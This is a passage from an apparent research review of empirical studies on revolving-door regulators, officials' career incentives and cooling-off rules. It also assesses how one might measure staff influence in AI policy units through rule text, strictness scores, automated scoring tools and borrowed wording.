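Duchin and Wang covered a much wider range of rules in their study of the heads of 50 US agencies between 2000 and 2022, which used 126,796 final rules and 538,514 enforcement cases. To score rule-making, they gave 4 points to an economically significant rule, 1 to a routine one and none to an administrative notice. They measured complexity by counting words, binding terms such as "must", and logical terms such as "if" and "or".

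Agencies under what the authors call revolving-door regulators scored 17 per cent higher on rule-making and took 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year. Their rules were also more complex. In the raw data, rule length was above the median in 58 per cent of the observations for these regulators and 42 per cent for the others. The authors conclude that the results fit competence and bureaucratic capital better than capture, because a captured regulator should do less.

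However, the result is weak evidence about moves into regulators, because Duchin and Wang count agency heads as revolving-door regulators only if they worked in the private sector for more than six months in a row before heading the agency and for more than six months afterwards. All other agency heads are in the comparison group, including those who came from a company and then retired or stayed in government. The shares below are calculated from their published averages.

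| Private sector before | Private sector after | Group in the study | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Revolving-door | 48% |
| Yes | No | Comparison | 21% |
| No | Yes | Comparison | 16% |
| No | No | Comparison | 15% |

About two in five members of the comparison group had therefore made the same kind of entry move as the revolving-door regulators. To isolate the effect of entry, a researcher would compare people with the same later career, such as those in the second and fourth rows. The definition also can't help anyone decide whom to appoint, because nobody knows at that point which candidates will return to the private sector. "Private sector" also includes any company or law firm, whether or not the agency regulates it.

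The paper gives its sample size as roughly 500 regulators in the introduction, 1,338 in the tables and more than 1,000 in the conclusion. If 1,338 different people had headed 50 agencies over 23 years, they would have lasted less than a year on average, but the average tenure in the data is about four years. So the number of people is probably close to 500, and 1,338 probably counts each person once for every year in office. The main regressions on rules and enforcement use between 726 and 1,192 observations. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), a later summary of the research, repeats both the 500 and the 1,338.

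The authors compare regulators within the same agency, which is sensible because a financial regulator writes different rules from a wildlife service. But an agency contributes to this comparison only if it has had both revolving-door heads and others. Five of the 50 agencies never had a revolving-door head, and two, the FCC and the Department of Energy, had only revolving-door heads. At the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, the revolving-door share was 78 per cent.

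The rule-making result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the result for penalties needs careful reading. Duchin and Wang report that total penalties were 486 per cent higher under revolving-door regulators, but at least a quarter of the observations had no penalties. They take the logarithm of one dollar plus the total, and on that scale going from no fines to a single $5,000 fine is a larger increase than going from $10 million to $100 million. The 486 per cent figure may therefore largely reflect how often an agency fined anyone. The 53 per cent figure is less sensitive to this because it is based on the number of actions, not dollars.

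### Officials who bring ideas

A banker who becomes a regulator brings a view of the world and ties to a former employer. Most people in an advisory network never worked for a company they go on to regulate, so studies of officials who had the same training or belong to the same school of thought are more relevant to them than studies of former bankers.

In *Neoliberal economists and capital account liberalization in emerging markets*, Chwieroth (2007) compared the professional training of more than 1,500 policymakers with their governments' decisions on capital account liberalisation, the lifting of controls on money that crosses a country's borders. Governments were more likely to lift these controls when neoliberal economists, meaning those whose training favoured free markets, formed a coherent team.

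The emphasis on teams matters for measuring influence because the group is a better unit of study than the individual. Suppose that three like-minded officials get a reform through, and that any two of them would have failed without the third. Each official's individual effect is then the whole reform, and adding up the three effects would count it three times. Anna's individual effect, by contrast, was misleadingly small because her runner-up was like-minded.

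Chwieroth's main difficulty is that governments choose their economists. A president who wants to open the economy will hire people who agree, and might well have opened it anyway. Leiteritz, in *Sustaining open capital accounts*, adds a reason to doubt that ideas are enough. Peru and Colombia both had elite economists who believed in free markets, both faced pressure from the International Monetary Fund, and both opened their capital accounts in the early 1990s. Then their policies diverged, which Leiteritz attributes to different relations between the state and business. The economists may have helped start the reform in both countries, but their presence does not explain why it lasted in only one.

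The best evidence that ideas alone can change official decisions comes from US judges. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) studies the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. The institute taught law and economics, an approach that assesses legal rules by their costs and incentives. According to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*, the course lasted two to three weeks, and its students included Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, who later sat on opposite wings of the Supreme Court. The institute's founder, Henry Manne, maintained that the course had no direct effect on how judges decided cases.

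The researchers obtained the attendance records and matched them to 380,000 appeals cases and a million criminal sentences. They then compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, a design known as an event study. For the appeals courts, the model is roughly

Y(j, t) = judge effect(j) + court-year effect(c, t) + β × After(j, t) + error,

where Y is a decision by judge *j* in year *t*, and After equals 1 once the judge has taken the course. The judge effect removes everything about a judge that stays the same, such as upbringing and party. The court-year effect removes anything that affected all the judges in court *c* that year, such as a new statute. What remains in β is the change in a judge's decisions after the course, compared with colleagues in the same court at the same time.

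Ash and colleagues report that after the course, judges used more economics language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, ruled more leniently in antitrust cases, and imposed more and longer criminal sentences. In an early draft that The Intercept (2018) covered, judges' votes against federal agencies on labour and environmental matters rose sharply once they had attended.

The course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and often had more applicants than places, which it filled first come, first served. The exact year in which a judge got in therefore depended a good deal on luck. This reduces the concern that judges chose to attend because they were already drifting towards free-market views. The results also held when the researchers controlled for characteristics that predicted when a judge would attend.

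Federal judges serve for life, so few are seeking another job, and the institute had never employed them the way a bank employs a future regulator. This leaves competence and shared beliefs as the main explanations. Judges who understand economics better might reasonably find more fault with agencies' reasoning. However, the course also affected cases far from antitrust or regulation. In Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017), an earlier draft, ideas such as "optimal deterrence" moved from one area of law to another, and trained judges gave prison sentences that were longer by about 20 per cent, or ten months. A general outlook explains these effects more easily than technical skill does.

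The longer prison sentences reported in that draft appeared after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom in sentencing in *United States v. Booker* (2005), and officials' beliefs matter more when they have room to act on them. The draft also found that judges who sat with trained colleagues began to use more economics language. If untrained judges pick up the ideas too, comparing them with trained judges in the same court will understate the course's effect.

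Ash and colleagues studied judges who were already in office when they encountered a set of ideas. An advisory network, by contrast, mostly finds people who already hold certain ideas and helps them into office. The study therefore shows that ideas can change decisions, but not how much a network changes policy by helping one person into office instead of another.

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) come closer to that question in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives*. They tracked staff who moved between House members' offices and found that members who had shared senior staff were more similar in how they voted and how effectively they got legislation through than one would otherwise expect. Of these studies, only this one tracks advisers who, like fellows in congressional offices, have no vote of their own. Its weakness is that staff tend to move between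 like-minded offices, so two members may share an aide because they already agree. The researchers can adjust only for the kinds of agreement they can measure.

### Which findings carry over to AI units?

The link between discretion and influence probably holds in the three AI units too. Staff in all three have some freedom over what to test, so a network's beliefs could affect that choice in any of them. However, only the staff in Brussels could turn those beliefs directly into demands on a company.

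If the effects of an old job wear off, as Toynbee's study and Wirsching's study of ministers suggest, the first years of a new unit deserve the most attention. The earliest recruits set up the testing methods and procedures that later staff inherit, and these could stay in use after the recruits lose the habits they brought from former employers.

Given Chwieroth's result on teams, fifteen fellows spread across fifteen congressional offices may have less effect than five in one small unit, where they can support one another's proposals. Five like-minded colleagues would make up about 14 per cent of the EU AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit. In a unit that small, network members would probably influence their colleagues, so comparing the two groups would miss part of the effect, as it would with the judges.

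The measure of background used for bankers does not work as well for AI. Financial companies have usually wanted looser financial rules, so having worked in finance is a fair guide to what a captured governor would do. Having worked in AI is a poorer guide, because the category would include both a safety researcher from OpenAI who favours strict rules and an investor who wants almost none. The different results for the IMF, the UN and the Bank for International Settlements suggest that even international institutions should not be treated as one kind of background. For AI, researchers would need to record what each person had argued for before taking office, which is possible for Dean Ball because he has published so much.

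Junior rank also makes an official's influence hard to measure. Researchers can reasonably credit a central bank governor or an agency head with some of what the institution does, but they can't credit a second-year fellow with a department's entire output, and most placements are at that level. Researchers can avoid this problem when they study the FCC and the courts, because each commissioner or judge casts a recorded vote, but the staff of AI units do not vote on test reports or guidelines.

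There is also far less data on the AI units. Ash and colleagues studied judges who had decided cases for years before they took the course. Many of the AI units' staff joined when the units were new, so there is no record of decisions made before they arrived.

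## Does the prospect of a later job change rules and their timing?

A placement often lasts only a year or two, so a fellow has to think about the next job soon after arriving. That job might be at the think tank the fellow came from, at an AI company or in the permanent civil service. The prospect can affect policy before anyone makes an offer. An official who plans to apply to a company next year may already hesitate to annoy it, and one who hopes to return to an advisory network may be reluctant to look softer or stricter on AI than the network wants.

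Career records show where officials went, but not what jobs they hoped for while in office. If officials who left for industry had been lenient, they may have been trying to get hired, or companies may have picked people who would have been lenient anyway. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) detects the hope of an industry job by looking for officials who avoid pay rises.

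### Pay that stops just short of a threshold

US law restricts what former officials may do for a new employer. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* lists a lifetime ban on switching sides in a particular matter the official worked on, and a two-year ban covering a broader range of issues.

For one year after leaving, senior officials also may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf to seek official action, and they may not represent or advise foreign entities. During that year, a former senior lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cannot sit in on a meeting with the agency's staff or write a comment letter on one of its proposed rules. But the lawyer can advise colleagues who are writing such a letter, and can discuss the rule with members of Congress.

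Basic salary determines whether an official counts as senior. The threshold was $172,400 in 2021, according to a summary by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. An official just below it who accepts a small rise therefore gives up a year of access to former colleagues after leaving government. Someone who plans to stay should accept the rise, while someone who plans to leave may prefer to turn down the promotion.

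The researchers obtained federal payroll records for 2004 to 2021. There are nearly 22 million of them, each covering one employee in one year. For each agency, they counted how many people fell into each narrow pay band, fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold, and extended the curve across it. The curve estimates what pay would look like if the threshold had no consequences. If there are more people just below the threshold than the curve predicts, and correspondingly fewer just above it, some of them have probably held their pay down. The share who respond is

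1 − (actual number just above the threshold ÷ number the curve predicts there).

If the curve predicts 100 people just above the threshold and only 68 are there, the share is 32 per cent. The March 2023 draft found that average, and clusters in 13 agencies, including the SEC. The October 2023 revision found clusters in 33 of 166 agencies and raised the average to 49 per cent. On average, the most an official would give up to stay below the threshold is about $6,400 a year.

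Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that nearly half the employees of these agencies are actively considering private-sector jobs. That goes too far, because the 49 per cent figure describes only people whose pay would otherwise have landed just above the threshold. Only 4.3 per cent of the agencies' employees were ever in the $5,000 band below it. Junior staff may be more or less interested in outside jobs, but this method can't measure their interest because their pay is too far below the threshold.

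The evidence is strong for people near the threshold. The SEC was exempt from the one-year restriction for about ten years, on the grounds that the restriction made recruitment difficult. Its inspector general criticised the exemption in 2011, and the agency announced in 2013 that the exemption would end, as the Project On Government Oversight's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule* recounts. SEC salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. A repeat of the analysis with a false threshold $20,000 lower found clusters in just two agencies.

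The people in the clusters had received more promotions and larger bonuses than their peers, so they were not weak performers stuck on a low grade. They were also more likely to leave government. Those who left were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists, though fewer than one in 200 did so.

The researchers' model suggests who should care most about the threshold. In its simplest form, the share of salary that an official will sacrifice is

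λ × θ × τ ÷ (r − μ).

Here λ is the rate at which outside offers arrive, θ is the appeal of the outside job relative to the government one, τ is the fraction of outside earnings that the restriction removes, r is the discount rate, and μ is the growth rate of pay. θ includes prestige and a sense of purpose as well as money. An AI company can raise θ with a high salary, but θ could also be high for a nonprofit if someone believes in its work enough to take a pay cut to return. A researcher who looks only at salaries would miss the nonprofit's appeal.

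### Do agencies with clusters write fewer rules?

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used the threshold to show that outside jobs affect how officials manage their pay. To find out whether such jobs also affect policy, they compared agencies with and without clusters. In the March draft, agencies with clusters had 51 per cent fewer paperwork regulations, which require people to file forms or report information. Complying with these regulations also took less time and money. Agencies with clusters were 24.5 per cent less likely to publish any rulemaking document in a given month.

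The researchers read this as a sign of capture, but the comparison is much weaker than the pay evidence. Agencies with clusters are more independent of the White House, face more lobbying and deal with better-paid industries. Many are financial regulators, which could have fewer forms than other agencies for reasons unrelated to staff careers. In the March draft, the researchers control for about 50 such features but still warn that whatever makes staff hold down their pay could itself reduce the regulatory burden.

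The size of the gap also depends heavily on which agencies count as having a cluster. It shrinks from 51 to 15 per cent, or about nine rules per agency, in the October draft, which covers a wider range of salaries and adjusts for the concentration of federal employees at the top of each pay grade. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles statistics, is one agency with a cluster. Its staff may well value outside jobs, but they have few opportunities to be lenient towards a future employer.

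The monthly figure is poor evidence that rules move more slowly. The average agency published something about rulemaking in 54.8 per cent of months. If publications came out at random, an agency with half as many would publish in about 33 per cent of months, even if each rule took as long as before. The lower figure may just reflect the smaller number of rules. The October draft leaves this result out of its main text. To measure delay, a researcher would have to time individual rules from one stage to the next.

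The finding on rule volume seems to contradict Duchin and colleagues, who found that agency heads who returned to the private sector had issued more rules, perhaps to signal their competence. Both findings can be true, because their research compares different heads of the same agency, while the payroll study compares different agencies.

Suppose a small financial regulator issues 10 rules a year under a head who stays in government and 12 under one who leaves for industry, while a large environmental agency issues 20 and 24. In both agencies, the heads who leave for industry issue 20 per cent more rules. If holding down one's pay is taken as a sign of interest in outside jobs, and the staff who do so work at the financial regulator, a comparison of the two agencies will link that interest to fewer rules, even though nobody in the example wrote fewer rules to please a future employer.

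Rank may matter too, because an agency head can more easily take public credit for a major rule than a staff lawyer who worked on one section of it can.

### Favours for a future employer

Researchers can better infer an official's motives when the official makes decisions about named companies, as US patent examiners do. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms where they might have sought work, especially in years when firms were hiring. The resulting patents received fewer citations, which suggests lower quality.

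The leniency towards firms that never hired the examiner is especially informative because it cannot result from firms hiring examiners who had always been generous to them.

Analysts at private firms show similar favouritism. Chicago Booth reports that credit analysts inflated ratings by about a fifth of a grade for companies they later joined. In the year before they left, equity analysts gave their future employers more favourable forecasts and downgraded those companies' competitors. Chicago Booth cautions that these patterns do not establish intent. An analyst who comes to admire a company may rate it highly and then apply to work there for that reason.

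The study of departing officials most relevant to AI policy may be one on genetically engineered crops, because it measures how quickly companies got approvals. In *Caught in the Revolving Door*, Katic and Kim (2023) studied officials at the US Department of Agriculture who left to become lobbyists. Companies got faster approvals only in the period immediately before an official joined them as an in-house lobbyist, not after. If companies had benefited mainly from the official's expertise or contacts, approvals should have sped up after the move, so the timing fits capture better.

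Faster approval was almost the only favour officials could offer a company. In the data for Katic's 2015 thesis, which contains an earlier version of the study, about 96 per cent of applications for field trials eventually succeeded, but the wait ranged from 0 to 452 days. The thesis cites an estimate that each day of delay could cost the seed company Monsanto up to $2 million in lost revenue. An official could therefore have helped a company greatly by speeding up its applications, without changing whether any were approved.

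However, only four of the 252 senior officials in the thesis went to crop companies. One of the four had run the department's food safety inspection agency, which did not approve the field trials. The thesis reports an advantage throughout an official's time in office, but the published article reports it only for the period just before the move. With so few moves, a couple of unusually quick approvals could affect when the advantage seems to begin.

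Companies in other fields seem to benefit after hiring a former regulator. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate posts. Companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left the agency within the previous two years, which the researchers attribute to that person's knowledge. Investors also seem to expect some benefit. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms' share prices rose by 0.6 per cent, relative to their industry, on the day they announced such a hire. The rise does not show whether investors valued the former regulator's knowledge, contacts or a favour already done.

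### Officials who get tougher

Several studies of finance suggest the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally got tougher results than the others. This supports deHaan's suggestion that government lawyers use hard cases to show their skill, although the study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

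Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) reported that job prospects had made SEC lawyers step up enforcement. The study cannot establish that, because skilled lawyers win more cases and also get more job offers. The lawyers who left might have been just as tough if law firms had never recruited from the SEC.

The end of the SEC's exemption offers a better test, because it made outside jobs less valuable for some lawyers and not for others. Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied 609 enforcement lawyers who were within $5,000 of the threshold at some point between 2010 and 2017. They estimated

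Enforcement = a × Above + β × (Above × After) + controls + error.

Above equals 1 for a lawyer over the threshold, and After equals 1 from 2014, when the restriction began to apply at the SEC. The coefficient β measures how much more enforcement increased among lawyers above the threshold than among those below it. The restriction makes a later job less attractive, so β should be positive if the hope of such a job makes lawyers lenient, and negative if it makes them tough.

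Lawyers above the threshold took more enforcement actions after the change, and brought more fraud cases and more contested cases. The paper interprets this as evidence of capture, but there are two reasons to be cautious.

First, lawyers could choose which side of the threshold to be on. The share of the sample below it rose from 64 per cent before the change to 94 per cent afterwards. By these percentages, only about 56 of the 1,502 annual records describe a lawyer above the threshold after the change. Those who accepted the restriction may have been the most devoted to enforcement, in which case they would have brought more cases anyway.

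The restriction also affects contacts far more than skill. A law firm cannot send a restricted lawyer to meet former colleagues at the SEC, but it can still use that lawyer's skill at arguing fraud cases. A lawyer who can no longer sell contacts has more reason to build a record in court. So β could be positive even if, as deHaan and colleagues believe, lawyers were trying to impress future employers. In Bils and Judd's related model of lobbying careers, officials' behaviour depends on whether their work in government adds to the value of their connections or substitutes for it.

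David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi collected a large sample of bank supervisors' CVs and compared their career moves with enforcement in each state. More supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and more people also joined the regulators. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more supervisors should leave when enforcement is weak. They favour a "schooling" explanation, in which complicated and demanding rules make a supervisor's knowledge more valuable. But the data are state totals, so they cannot show whether the supervisors who left were the tough ones.

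They also found that the most educated regulators stayed for the shortest time. Losing good supervisors early could weaken regulation even if none of them ever did a bank a favour. Seru told PBS he doubted that fixing the revolving door would make regulation work well.

Congressional aides are closer to the position of many AI fellows. Shepherd and You found in *Exit Strategy* that members of Congress were more productive legislators when they employed staff who later became lobbyists, especially in the staff member's last term. Their bills also shifted towards subjects that interest lobbying clients, such as health, and their offices gave lobbying firms more access. An ambitious aide may therefore help produce more legislation and also steer it towards subjects that interest future clients. Productive members may also attract ambitious aides, but that would not easily explain why the pattern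 is strongest in the aide's last term.

### Why the direction differs

Whether a tough decision helps or hurts an official's job prospects depends on who is likely to do the hiring.

| Official | Likely next employer | What a tough decision means for that employer | Pattern found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Applicant or its law firm | A lost patent | More lenient to future employers |
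| Agriculture official | Crop company | A delayed product | Faster approvals just before the move |
| SEC trial lawyer | Law firm that defends companies | More demand for its services | Tougher results in most offices |
| Bank supervisor | Bank | Higher costs, but more need for people who know the rules | More exits when enforcement is intense |

A law firm earns more when the SEC is active and does not pay its clients' fines, whereas a crop company bears the cost of a slow approval itself. Visibility also matters, because anyone can look up who won a court case, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether an application took 40 days instead of 80 because an official helped. In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) argue more generally that researchers and policymakers should stop treating the revolving door as a single practice.

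Whether a study can detect favouritism also depends on its data. Studies of patents can compare how one examiner treated different firms, so they can detect favouritism even if the patent office as a whole was strict. State totals of enforcement actions by bank supervisors would miss it, because one supervisor's favour to one bank hardly changes the total. A study using these totals could therefore correctly find that a revolving door goes with more enforcement overall, even while some officials are helping a future employer.

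AI units make decisions of both kinds. A tester at the UK AI Security Institute who finds a dangerous flaw in a model demonstrates a skill that AI companies want to hire, and the model's developer may be glad to learn of the flaw before release. The tester's incentives are like those of the SEC trial lawyer. An official at the EU AI Office who negotiates commitments in a structured dialogue has incentives more like the patent examiner's. The terms could cost one company a great deal, and outsiders may never learn what else the official could have demanded.

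None of these studies covers officials who hoped to return to a think tank or foundation. Such an employer would presumably reward work that advances its aims, whether that means stricter rules or lighter ones. But an official who already shares those aims would do the same work without the incentive, so the effect of a hoped-for job would be very hard to separate from the effect of belief.

### Do cooling-off periods work?

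A cooling-off period bars former officials from lobbying or contacting former colleagues for a time after they leave office. The evidence that such periods improve policy is limited. In a review of earlier research, Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Marc Law and Cheryl Long of US state commissioners who regulate utilities. Restrictions on the commissioners' later jobs temporarily lowered electricity prices for industrial customers, which suggests that the commissioners were tougher on power companies. Prices for homes and shops did not change. Commissioners under these restrictions also served shorter terms and had trouble finding private-sector work, which may mean that the restrictions discouraged better candidates.

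For state legislators, James Strickland found in 2020 that longer cooling-off periods did not significantly reduce the rate at which they became lobbyists.

Congress set its own pay threshold in 2007, barring staff who earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers in Congress for a year after they leave. Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman found that fewer covered staff then became lobbyists, but that demand for staff who were not covered rose by an equivalent amount. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* used congressional pay records from 2001 to 2016 to show that some staff also kept their salaries below the threshold. According to PoliSciData, these staff were more likely than similar colleagues to become lobbyists, and they brought in more revenue at the start of their lobbying careers.

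A salary threshold of this kind would miss most AI fellows. At the usual congressional salary of $174,000, it comes to $130,500, while most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 in 2023. The threshold makes sense only if influence rises with pay, which is doubtful in a field where a junior specialist may be the only person in the office who understands the technology. Bolton and McCrain (2023) found in *A foot out the door* that policy expertise and closeness to political decisions both predict which federal employees leave to become lobbyists. A rule based on those two factors would fit the problem better than one based on salary, but it would be harder to write and enforce.

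Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their model to estimate what other rules would do.

| Change | Leniency | Supply of people willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the one-year restriction to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Abolish the restriction | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Double the cost to officials of being lenient, through closer monitoring | −50% | −4.1% |

The longer restriction achieves little because officials can avoid it by holding down their pay. They cannot avoid monitoring this way. However, the model assumes that leniency improves an official's job prospects, so its estimates would not apply to officials who get ahead by being tough, as the SEC lawyers may have done. Monitoring would also be hard to carry out in an AI unit, because the monitor would need to know enough about the technology to recognise a lenient test.

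The effect on recruitment may be larger than the model implies. Research summarised by the Cato Institute found that after US states adopted cooling-off laws, fewer new candidates ran for the legislature and incumbents were less likely to leave. AI units already compete for staff with companies that can pay far more. A strict exit rule would also most affect people who plan to stay in government for only a couple of years, including many of the specialists these units hope to attract.

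## Which outcomes could reveal influence in an AI risk unit?

Staff in AI units cast no recorded votes, so researchers studying whether a placement changed policy have to use less direct measures, such as the text of a rule, how long it took, or the work the unit chose to do. All of these can change for reasons unrelated to staff.

### Binding words

The simplest way to measure how much a rule demands is to count the words that impose duties. RegData, a widely used dataset of US regulation, counts "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) describes two objections to this count, that it ignores waivers and exemptions and that it treats a duty on the agency like a duty on a company.

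Suppose a draft includes the sentence "Developers must report serious incidents to the agency". Adding "The agency must publish a yearly summary" doubles the number of requirements but gives developers no new duties. If an official then adds "unless the developer has signed a voluntary testing agreement" to the first sentence, the number of requirements stays at two, even though the reporting duty may no longer apply to any leading company.

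Officials rarely soften "must" to "may" between a proposed rule and its final version. *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (Leahey) compared 954 proposed US rules with their final versions, one obligation at a time, and found that only about 0.6 per cent of the surviving obligations changed between mandatory and permissive. An official's influence is more likely to affect which obligations the final rule includes.

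### Strictness scores

Human readers can take exemptions into account. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) sets out a scale from 1 to 5 and asks evaluators to calculate how well they agree before they discuss their differences. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means the evaluators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is common. If two people each label 90 per cent of changes as minor, they would agree on 82 per cent of changes by chance. If they agree on 91 per cent, kappa is only 0.5. On a five-point scale, weighted kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

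Under the framework, researchers should not interpret a small difference in scores until they know how closely the evaluators agree and have confirmed that the result holds under other weights. A total score can also hide a change, because a rule that becomes stricter on safety but weaker on individual rights may keep the same total. In a study of placements, the evaluators should not know which texts a network's staff worked on, because those who expect a safety network to write strict rules may rate its texts as stricter.

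Software can score far more documents than people can. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores AI policies on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The tool splits each document into overlapping 200-word passages and uses a language model to represent each passage's meaning as a list of numbers. It then compares the passages with 31 topic descriptions, covering topics such as incident reporting and export controls. The best-matching passage sets the document's score on each topic, and a weighted average of the topic scores gives the score for each goal.

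The scores measure what a document is about, not how strict it is. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the tool does not distinguish between promoting, restricting and exempting something. A clause requiring incident reports and one abolishing them could both score highly on incident reporting.

The evidence on the tool's accuracy is limited. Its highest-scoring goal matched the researchers' category for 73 of 91 documents, an error rate of about 20 per cent. But the researchers had used the same documents to build the tool, so it may do worse on new ones. They also ran it on 883 documents from a Georgetown University database and spot-checked the results by hand. They report that the results were broadly similar to other models' classifications, but give no error rate against human coders.

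The tool also does not separate the goals well. The Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of US antitrust law, scored almost as high for national security (40.71) as for antitrust (41.15). The 20 documents that the researchers had chosen as models of safety and security policy scored higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety and security (53.3). The tool would therefore be a poor way to find out whether the UK institute, which replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, shifted its work in the same way.

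The published tables also seem to contain mistakes. The AI Overwatch Act, the Remote Access Security Act and a set of export controls on AI models have identical scores on all six national security topics, to two decimal places. Their overall national security scores differ, and only the export controls' overall score fits the six topic scores. The other two rows are probably copying errors, so anyone using the scores should rerun the public code.

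The tool's demonstration website is not a substitute, because it uses commercial language models for scoring. When Carvão and colleagues gave several such models the same defence law and instructions, Gemini 3 Pro scored the law 71.3 for national security and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored it 38.75. A researcher who changed models during a study could mistake the difference for a change in policy.

### Thresholds and exemptions

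Numbers in a rule, such as the 30 days' notice in Anna's rule, are easier to interpret. But the effect of a threshold depends on which models are near it. Raising a computing-power threshold tenfold may change nothing if every leading model is still far above it, while a small increase may exempt one company.

It is therefore better to record which models and companies the rule covers than to record the threshold alone. A list of companies also helps to test for capture, because it would show whether an exemption benefits only an official's former employer. The researcher should draw up the list for a fixed date, such as the day the rule appears, because the same threshold will cover more companies each year as they build larger models, even if officials do nothing.

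### Borrowed wording

An official who brings a network's ideas into a rule may also bring some of its phrases. Carvão and colleagues describe a project in which Pham and others at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University traced how wording spread among 1,804 US bills on AI and automated decisions. The same methods could automate the comparison between Dean Ball's papers and the AI Action Plan.

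However, shared wording does not show how the phrase got into the rule. The phrase may have come into both the rule and the paper from a statute or an international standard, or the network may have sent its paper to the agency as a public comment.

Organisations often cite their own research in public comments, so an agency can easily receive it without employing anyone who used to work there. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US dockets about AI. Of the 779 commenters whose self-citations they counted, 56 per cent cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight of them, including 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities, made 55 per cent of these self-citations.

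Tran and colleagues also found that universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. The researchers see little support for the idea that industry captures AI regulators through public comments alone. They could not test whether the evidence changed any rule, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation.

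To measure borrowing, a researcher could take the distinctive phrases in a rule, remove any that also appear in the statute or the docket, and calculate

share found in the network's earlier papers − share found in comparable groups' earlier papers.

A large positive result would suggest that the network's ideas reached the agency privately, perhaps through a placement or a phone call. A result near zero would be only weak evidence that the network had no influence, because a competent drafter rewrites borrowed ideas in the agency's own legal style.

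### From draft to final text

Influence could be measured by how much a rule changes between its proposed and final versions, though estimates of that change vary widely. Leahey found that 32 per cent of proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. Fan and Yao examined 12,243 proposed obligations from the Environmental Protection Agency and found that nearly half survived unchanged and that the agency dropped only 210.

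Differences between agencies may explain some of the gap, since Leahey's survival rates range from about 19 per cent at the Interior Department to 57 per cent at the Treasury. The matching method probably explains more. Leahey's software counts a heavily reworded obligation as lost, while Fan and Yao's accepts much looser matches and counts the same obligation as modified.

Similar wording can also hide a change in meaning. If Anna's agency cut the notice period from 30 days to 10, the old and new sentences would be almost identical, but companies would have to act differently. Fan and Yao tested for this by reading 150 pairs of obligations, without seeing the software's labels, and judging whether a company would need to change its behaviour. Their kappa with each other on whether a change was editorial or substantive was 0.816. The software's kappa with their agreed answers was 0.137, barely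 better than chance. Among the obligations that attracted the most comments, the software had labelled 58 as lightly edited, but the corrected count was 15.

Even an accurate measure of the distance would not show who caused the changes. Fan and Yao matched comments to only 684 of the 12,243 obligations, and most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. They suggest that White House review, second thoughts within the agency, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits may explain many of these revisions.

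A placed fellow's influence can also produce either a small or a large distance. If the fellow writes the first draft and gets what the network wants, the text will hardly change afterwards. If the fellow joins after the proposal and is just as successful, the text may change a lot. A researcher needs to know when the fellow worked on the rule before deciding which result would count as influence.

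How often an agency cites a network's work when it explains a final rule is also an unreliable measure of influence. Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), cited by Tran and colleagues, examines 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they did so to build a record they could defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

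This casts doubt on studies that treat a citation as a sign of influence. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) uses citations of lawmakers' comments in final rules to measure how responsive the Securities and Exchange Commission is to Congress. It finds that the Commission responds more to the quality of a comment than to the lawmaker's power. Good comments may simply be harder to leave unanswered.

### Before the first public draft

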